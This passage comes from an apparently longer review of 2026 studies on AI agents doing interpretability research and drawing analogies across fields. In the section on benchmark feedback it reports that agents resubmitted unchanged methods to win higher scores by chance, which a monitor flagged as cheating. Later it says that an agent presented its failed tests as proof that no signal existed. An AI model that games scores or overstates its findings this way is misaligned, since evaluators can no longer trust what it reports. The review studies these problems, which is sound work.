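Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Choosing the best of a few human ideas per problem also inflated the human result, but by less.

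A second comparison is more informative about whether the researchers' years of experience helped. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from a different human idea, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. If experience had given the researchers a better sense of where to begin, the runs started from human ideas should have done better. However, the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair trial, and a proposal contains only the part of a researcher's judgement that can be written down.

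The agents also depended on stored experience. Each new attempt began in a fresh session with a file of earlier results, and the five agents shared a forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one test, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3 per cent. The researchers ran each version only once, so chance could explain the difference, but it is consistent with the table above.

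Fast feedback can reward something other than better research. In a mild example, frequent scoring led some agents to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind.

The study shows that a couple of days of trial and error can beat a few years of experience when a benchmark can score each attempt. Some interpretability tasks allow similar scoring. For example, an agent looking for an SAE feature can measure how well the feature separates one set of texts from another, and it could probably improve by trial and error too. The result is much weaker evidence about working out what a circuit does, because no benchmark score can establish that for a network nobody has explained.

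### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research tasks without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose findings the agents could not look up, and gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for computing. Kirgis and colleagues then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results.

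Both questions are close to interpretability. One is whether a language model's personality traits correspond to separate changes in its weights that a person can measure and combine. The other is how to build an alarm that uses the internals of a tabular-data model to detect a drop in the model's accuracy.

The agents did all the engineering and began with ideas that resembled the researchers' own early ones, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours based on small tests, though it had 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then wrote a paper claiming that no such signal existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five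 hours.

These agents did not know how little a failed test on a small dataset proves, which is something experience plausibly teaches. The same kind of knowledge makes a researcher suspicious of an ablation that does no harm. The main flaws did appear in the agents' automated reviews, but they were listed among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. So the agents could recognise the flaws but could not tell which ones mattered most.

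It is less clear that the agents needed years of experience. The human researchers had spent months on the same questions and used far more computing, so those months may have mattered more than their earlier careers. More running time alone would probably not have closed the gap, because both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also required each agent to produce a paper, which may have pushed the agents to present failures as findings.

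Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but stronger models have come out since. This study's findings still apply better to open questions in interpretability than those from the games or the scored tasks, because its agents also had to decide, without an answer to check against, whether a negative result came from the model or from a weak experiment.

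## Whether language models and agents notice structural fit across fields

An agent with years' worth of stored results would still have to connect them with an idea from outside interpretability. This takes both retrieval (thinking of the idea) and mapping (working out how it corresponds to the results). Gick and Holyoak's participants found retrieval much harder. Studies from 2026 mostly test language models on one or the other, and they suggest that models also find retrieval harder.

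### Mapping a source that somebody supplies

In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for ten everyday products. In one condition, each product came with a random source, such as a cactus, a beehive or a government, and the participant named a property of the source and turned it into a feature of the product. In the other, there was no source, and the participant looked for a need the product failed to meet. About a thousand other people rated the ideas.

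A random source raised the average originality rating of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 out of 5. It made no clear difference to the models' ideas, which were more original to begin with. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained only when the source was distant from the product, by 0.12 points on the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 on the most distant tenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that models already reach fairly distant ideas without help, so a source has to be very distant to add anything.

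People and models also borrowed different features of the source object. When the source was a cactus, people proposed a backpack with a thorny texture to deter thieves, while a model proposed tiny spines that condense water from the air and channel it into a reservoir. When it was a pickle, people proposed a car with bumpy green paint, and a model proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches. The study's first author scored all 1,400 ideas of this kind from 1 (only the surface carried over) to 5 (only the structure carried over). The models' ideas clustered near the structural end and the people's near the surface end.

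This is good evidence that models can map structure from a source they are given, but weaker evidence that they do so better than people, because one person did all the scoring and the participants had little reason to look for mechanisms. Gentner and her colleagues found that people do attend to structure when a task calls for it.

A product feature also can't be false in the way an explanation can, and nobody built the car with the brine capsules. An agent that compared a circuit to an immune system might map one onto the other just as fluently, but only an intervention would show whether the circuit behaves as the mapping predicts.

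### Thinking of a source

When models choose the source themselves, they tend to draw on the same few fields. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, gave ten models sentences and short stories and collected ten analogies for each. Another model identified the field of each analogy and grouped similar ones. Even when the models were prompted for diverse analogies, the ten usually fell into only about two groups. Grok 4.5 had the highest average, at 3.5 groups, and Qwen3-8B averaged fewer than two. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers. Some models' analogies also overlapped heavily, so asking a second model may add little.

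Forcing analogies to be more varied usually lowered their quality. On Phi-4-mini, a small model, the method that produced the most variety cut average quality from 4.28 to 3.80 out of 5. On Mistral-7B, a different method lowered quality by only 0.11 points, but it raised the number of groups just slightly, from 1.97 to 2.27.

No people did this task, and many of the inputs were metaphors and sayings that have conventional answers. A narrow range is also harmless if it includes the right idea. Fourier analysis, for instance, is an obvious suggestion for a repeating pattern. The narrowness matters more when the idea that fits is obscure.

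Models search more widely if they first have to describe the structure of the problem. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, tested this on biomedical research problems. The model first lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them, then describes a problem in another field that shares some of those relations. In a second prompt, the researchers ask it to use that analogy to find a solution. In one case, the model compared a drug-releasing cancer implant to a leaking underground storage tank, with the drug as the contaminant and healthy tissue as the water that needs protecting. The model then suggested software that hydrologists use to predict how pollution spreads through groundwater.

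They compared this procedure with two simpler prompts, one for a solution and the other for a solution from a different field. The first row of the table gives an estimate of how many of the 150 solutions were distinct, counting near-duplicates as a fraction of a solution. The other rows give the share of solutions that a model judged new.

| | Asked for a solution | Asked for one from another field | Asked for an analogy first |
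|---|---|---|---|
| Different solutions among 150 | 5.8 | 8.3 | about 16 |
| New solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| New solutions, GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| New solutions, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

Human judges also rated the analogy procedure's solutions as more novel than the second prompt's 78 per cent of the time, and as reasonable 67 per cent of the time.

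The procedure changed retrieval much more than mapping. A model scored how insightful each mapping was, and the scores were similar for all three prompts. But the analogies came from much more distant fields. For Claude, the distance score rose from 2.29 with the simplest prompt to 6.99. So the models could already draw on distant fields but rarely did until they had described the problem as a set of relations. Petersen and colleagues make a similar point about people's memories.

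Shen, Druckmann and Zou also applied four of the borrowed ideas to real data. One problem was predicting how different cell lines respond to a disturbance. Existing methods mostly predicted the average response and missed the variation. The language model compared the cells to consumers who react differently to the same economic policy, and proposed a finite mixture model, a statistical method that treats a population as several hidden groups. Combining the mixture model with an existing method cut the error in the predicted range of responses from 1.65 to 0.13.

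Another idea came from chess programs, which can score a piece by the square it stands on, blending one table of values for the opening with another for the endgame. The model applied this to short strands of genetic material, where a motif's effect depends on its position, by blending a table for the ends of the strand with one for the middle. Combined with standard features, this method beat the best published results on two of the six datasets in each of two tests.

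These four cases are better evidence than a novelty score because the ideas had to work on data. However, the researchers implemented only one "promising" solution per problem, so the successes are weak evidence of how often the procedure works. The analogy also may not always have been necessary. Statisticians use mixture models for many kinds of population, and a language model might have suggested one if someone had just asked it for a way to represent hidden groups.

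The researchers had also told the model what was wrong with the existing methods, for example that they captured only the average response. People who had worked with the data made that diagnosis. For a network that nobody has studied, the agent would have to make the diagnosis itself, and familiarity with the target may help most there. Liu and colleagues describe a study that suggests familiarity helps. Goldwater and colleagues (2021) asked people to complete the sentence "a floating balloon is like __ because __". Novices mentioned other things in the air, such as kites and leaves. Expert geoscientists mostly mentioned things that rise for the same reason, such as warm water in a cold sea. The experts' knowledge of why things float seems to have changed what came to mind. But they knew about both balloons and warm water, so the study can't separate the effect of familiarity with the target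 from that of familiarity with the source.

### Recognising a source in a list

A model that cannot think of the right source may still recognise it. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from ideas that researchers had carried from one topic to another. They used a language model to search the citations in published papers from 26 fields for those where the citing paper had borrowed an idea from an unrelated topic. The first check removed about 91 per cent of the citations, mostly because they only gave background. For each remaining citation, a model then wrote a short statement of the problem that left out the borrowed idea.

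They define an analogy in Gentner's terms. Let $R_q$ be the relations in the problem, $R_d$ the relations in the other paper, and $M$ a pairing of objects in one with objects in the other. The shared relations are

$$S = \{\, r(o_1,\ldots,o_k) \in R_q : r(M(o_1),\ldots,M(o_k)) \in R_d \,\}.$$

An analogy needs at least two pairs of objects and one shared relation. For example, diffusion models, which generate images, learn by gradually converting complicated data into simple noise. A 1997 physics paper describes how to move a system from one equilibrium state to another. The data and the noise correspond to the two states, and the shared relation is that one is converted into the other.

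This is a weaker condition than structural fit, which requires a connected system of relations. The slide rule would pass as an analogy for the network that does modular addition, because numbers correspond to lengths and combining two gives a third. But Jung and colleagues also require the borrowed idea to help solve the problem, which would probably exclude the slide rule.

The test has 1,300 problems, each with 151 candidate papers. One of them supplied the idea, and the other 150 look relevant but don't help. The best of eleven search tools ranked the right paper in its top ten for 26 per cent of the problems, compared with 7 per cent for a random order. SPECTER2, a tool built for scientific papers, did so for only 9 per cent. A language model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, compared the candidates in a knockout tournament. It ranked the right paper in its top ten for 81 per cent of the problems and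 first for 58 per cent.

The difference between 26 and 81 per cent resembles the effect of Gick and Holyoak's hint, since the language model only had to recognise a useful idea among a limited set of candidates. Even as a measure of recognition, 81 per cent may be too high. MiMo was probably trained on some of the original papers and could recall their solutions. A language model had also labelled the unhelpful candidates, and a second language model might share its biases, although a human annotator largely agreed with the labels.

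Jung and colleagues also tried HyDE, a method closer to unaided retrieval. A language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the query, and a search tool looks for papers that resemble the passage. With a tool that only matches words, this raised the success rate from 16 to 44 per cent. The passage helps only if it contains words from the right paper, so the model must often have guessed the source field or something near it. Here, too, the model may have made some of its guesses from memory.

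Memory is less likely to explain their results from training. They trained three search tools on 10,573 other examples of borrowed ideas, and the best then reached 70 per cent. Two of the tools improved substantially even on problems from a broad area of science, such as the life sciences, that the researchers had left out of the training. So training on many past cases of borrowing can teach a tool something general about which ideas transfer, even if it has no experience of the systems those ideas apply to.

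In interpretability, the hard part is stating the problem. A model wrote each query after reading the abstract of the paper that had solved the problem, so it could use the terms that turned out to matter. Before Nanda plotted the neurons of the modular addition network, someone writing an equivalent query could have mentioned only sums and remainders. Afterwards they could have mentioned repeating patterns, which strongly suggest Fourier analysis. Experiments may therefore help an agent retrieve an idea by letting it write a better query, but another agent could use the same query without having run the experiments.

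### A system that joins a library to experiments

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that can both search papers from other fields and run experiments on networks. One agent proposes hypotheses, a second runs experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. The first agent can search a knowledge graph of about 13,000 interpretability studies, linked by the methods, components and tasks they discuss, and a second graph of 43 million papers from 26 fields.

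Mechanist searches both graphs by rewriting the question in each field's vocabulary. When asked whether language and reasoning are separable in language models, it searches the interpretability graph for work on reasoning circuits, and the other graph for work on whether the brain's language areas are separate from areas active in many difficult tasks. It also writes a hypothetical abstract for each search, the method that helped in Jung's test.

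In this example, the language model introduces the brain before the search begins. The library supplies details about the brain, but it may do little to suggest a new field. Mechanist also limits results to papers relevant to the original question and gives extra weight to highly cited ones. These are sensible ways to avoid useless results, but they could exclude an obscure paper whose only connection to the question is its structure.

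Wang, Fang and colleagues tested what the knowledge graph contributes by removing it. They had Mechanist generate 140 hypotheses on a topic, then used SPECTER2 to turn each into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}_i$, so that hypotheses on similar subjects lie close together. They measured diversity as the average distance from the centre of the set:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{c}\rVert, \qquad \mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i.$$

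Without the graph, diversity was lower and stopped growing sooner as the number of hypotheses increased.

This measures how widely the hypotheses range, not whether any of them fits a network. Suppose four hypotheses lie along a line at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their centre is 2.5 and their average distance from it is 1. If an absurd hypothesis at 10 replaces the one at 4, the centre moves to 4 and the average distance rises to 3, so the set counts as three times as diverse even though it has become worse. SPECTER2 is also poor at detecting structure, as its 9 per cent in Jung's test shows, so two hypotheses could be far apart by this measure even if they described the same mechanism in different words.

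It is also unclear whether the extra diversity came from other fields. Wang, Fang and colleagues use the term "scientific knowledge graph" for the 13,000 interpretability studies in one place and for both collections in another. If they removed only the interpretability studies, the result does not show whether the 43 million other papers added any diversity.

They also compared Mechanist's hypotheses with those of Claude Code and AI Scientist, an earlier research system. All three ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and wrote ten hypotheses on each of four subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, and Mechanist's scored highest. But these scores don't measure whether a hypothesis is true, so they might not fall if Mechanist borrowed an idea that didn't fit. The unfamiliar source could even make the idea seem newer.

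The evidence is better for Mechanist's experiments. Human experts scored its attempts to reproduce 16 interpretability findings roughly 9 to 13 per cent higher than Claude Code's. Mechanist has a library of 32 methods, with instructions that include the common ways each can fail. These instructions put part of hands-on familiarity in writing, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in scores came from the library rather than the rest of the system.

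### The belief heads

The clearest case of a borrowed idea in Mechanist concerns belief. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A language model may wrongly answer Los Angeles when asked where the final is, or New Jersey when asked where James thinks it is. Mechanist separated these two questions from a third in which nobody's belief comes up, and looked for the attention heads responsible for each kind of answer.

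In Pythia-1B, a small open model, it found one head that mattered for reporting James's belief. Setting this head's output to zero reduced accuracy on questions about his belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the factual questions stayed at 0.71. Removing three other heads instead reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on James's belief to 1.00. In both cases the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and removing random heads changed little.

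Each question offered two answers, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores of 0.34 and 0.21 mean the model had started to prefer the wrong answer. Without the first head, it tended to give the fact even when asked about James, and without the other three, it tended to repeat what James believed. The first head and the other three therefore seem to push the answer in opposite directions.

A small classifier guessed what kind of question the model faced, and Mechanist amplified the matching heads. This also raised accuracy, by 15.3, 8.8 and 3.5 percentage points on three sizes of Pythia. Telling the model in the prompt which kind of answer to give raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points.

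The heads may still not be specific to belief. The prompt states that James believes the final "is held in Los Angeles" and then that James thinks the final "is held in". An induction head would favour Los Angeles here because it followed the same words earlier. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because removing a head that only copied should have improved the factual answers, and they did not improve. But removing random heads can't show what the important heads respond to. A better control would replace James with something that has no beliefs, such as an old brochure that lists the final in Los Angeles. If the same head mattered just as much when the model was asked where the brochure lists the final, it would be a head for reporting statements in general.

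Wang, Fang and colleagues compare the two kinds of mistake to two effects from cognitive science. In altercentric interference, another person's belief distorts someone's judgement of the facts. In egocentric interference, someone's own knowledge distorts their judgement of what another person believes. The researchers call this parallel "convergent support" for their theory.

The paper uses cognitive science in two ways. In describing the library, it says that research on human belief and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think) motivated the division into three questions, and that this division guided the experiments. So a general idea from psychology probably came first. The specific comparison with altercentric and egocentric interference appears after the results, and nothing in the paper indicates that it shaped an experiment.

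Even the general idea may have come from elsewhere. The paper cites a 2025 study by Suzgun and colleagues, which found that language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. That finding would have been enough to suggest the questions without any psychology. People can also set Mechanist's research goal and guide its later steps. Its logs could show whether the agent retrieved the psychology papers before it wrote the questions, and whether a person had already suggested the subject.

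The division into three questions led to the prediction that the two kinds of mistake might depend on different parts of the network, and the ablations support it. The parallel with the two kinds of interference adds almost nothing. Any system that has to keep a fact separate from a conflicting belief can mistakenly let the belief affect the fact or the fact affect the belief. Cognitive science has a name for each mistake, so the parallel would have held whatever the mechanism was. It matches the network's mistakes with people's, whereas structural fit requires a match with the relations among the network's parts.

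The paper's test could not have shown that the parallel was wrong, but a prediction from child development could have. Three-year-olds can usually say where a toy really is, but when asked where somebody else thinks it is, they tend to give its real location. Most children grow out of this by about the age of five. If the network developed in the same way, it should have learned to answer the factual questions before the questions about James. Mechanist found the reverse. Pythia-1B was good at reporting James's belief after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and learned to disregard that belief on the factual questions later and more gradually. The comparison is imperfect, because children have to infer the other person's belief, whereas the prompt states it.

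Mechanist's other case studies don't involve a borrowed explanation of this kind. In one, it increased the activity of an SAE feature in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The feature is associated with helices, a common shape in proteins, and the predicted helical content of the resulting proteins rose from 43.8 to 56.6 per cent. This study applied an interpretability method to biology rather than bringing an idea from another field into interpretability.

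### Other cases from 2026

A brief search found no documented case from 2026 in which an agent's own experiments on a network led it to an idea from another field. The belief heads come closest, but the idea from psychology came either before or after the experiments.

The agents' tasks may explain this. The agents that Tan and colleagues tested only had to find the feature for a given concept, so ideas from other fields would not have helped them. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built explained one component at a time, while a borrowed idea such as rotation describes how several components work together.

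Marin-Llobet and Ferrando gave their agent more freedom by letting it choose which features to study, but it still only describes the text that activates them. An agent could do this perfectly without needing an analogy. Hardly anyone has given agents a task that calls for noticing structural fit, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that they can't do it.

### A proposed test

Nobody appears to have run the following proposed experiment. Its designers would train several dozen small networks whose solutions match ideas from other fields, much as the modular addition network matches rotation. They would keep the list of ideas secret and avoid any match already in print, because a model could have memorized it. Before the test, they would confirm each match with their own interventions.

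Some of the networks should come in pairs that learned the same task in different ways, as small networks can with modular addition. An agent that guesses the idea from the task alone would give the same answer for both networks in a pair and be wrong about at least one.

Three copies of the same model would study each network. The first would run experiments on it. The second would read the first copy's log, which would be cut off before the first mention of any idea from another field so that the second copy could not repeat the answer. The third would have only a description of the task and the network's design, with access to published papers. The thought experiment about agents A and B suggests that the first two should do about equally well if the log is complete, so the most important comparison is how much better they do than the third.

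A fourth copy would also be useful. It would read a log of the same length about a different network, then get a few basic measurements of the new network. The third copy would try again with the same measurements. If the fourth copy did better than the third, experience with one network would have helped with another, which is closer to what the invented researcher gained in six weeks.

To measure retrieval, the designers would ask each copy to name the idea that best fits the network, without a list. They would accept different names for the same idea, such as rotation and Fourier analysis. Copies that failed would then see the right idea among 20 plausible ones. A copy that picked it out and explained how it matches the network would have been able to map the idea but not to think of it unprompted.

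Naming the right idea is not enough, because a copy could recognise a wavy plot and say "Fourier" without understanding the network. Each copy would therefore also predict the results of new interventions. In the modular addition network, for example, the idea of rotation implies that removing all but five frequencies should do no harm. The designers would score

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with idea}} - A_{\text{without idea}},$$

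where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. A copy that got 31 of 40 predictions right with the idea and 24 without it would have gained 17.5 percentage points. An idea that was only a decoration, as the parallel with altercentric interference seems to be, would gain nothing.

*EurekaBench* (2026) is a partial precedent for this scoring. It gives an agent credit for a mechanism in an animal's nervous system only if a judge can derive particular scientific insights step by step from that mechanism. Patterns that appear only in the saved data don't count, and neither do insights that rely on the judge's own knowledge of the animal. The proposed test would need the same rule, because a model could predict many interventions from its general knowledge of transformers.

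If there were only 20 networks, and the copy that ran experiments named the right idea for ten while the copy with only papers named it for four, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With 60 networks and the same success rates, chance would be very unlikely to produce the gap.

Finding enough networks would be the hardest part. The designers can only use matches they have noticed themselves, which may be the easier ones. A small network with a tidy solution will also probably fit its idea better than a large language model would. The designers could partly allow for this by giving some of the networks to interpretability researchers who haven't seen the list. If these researchers also failed to name the ideas, a poor result for the agents would be weak evidence about what they lack.
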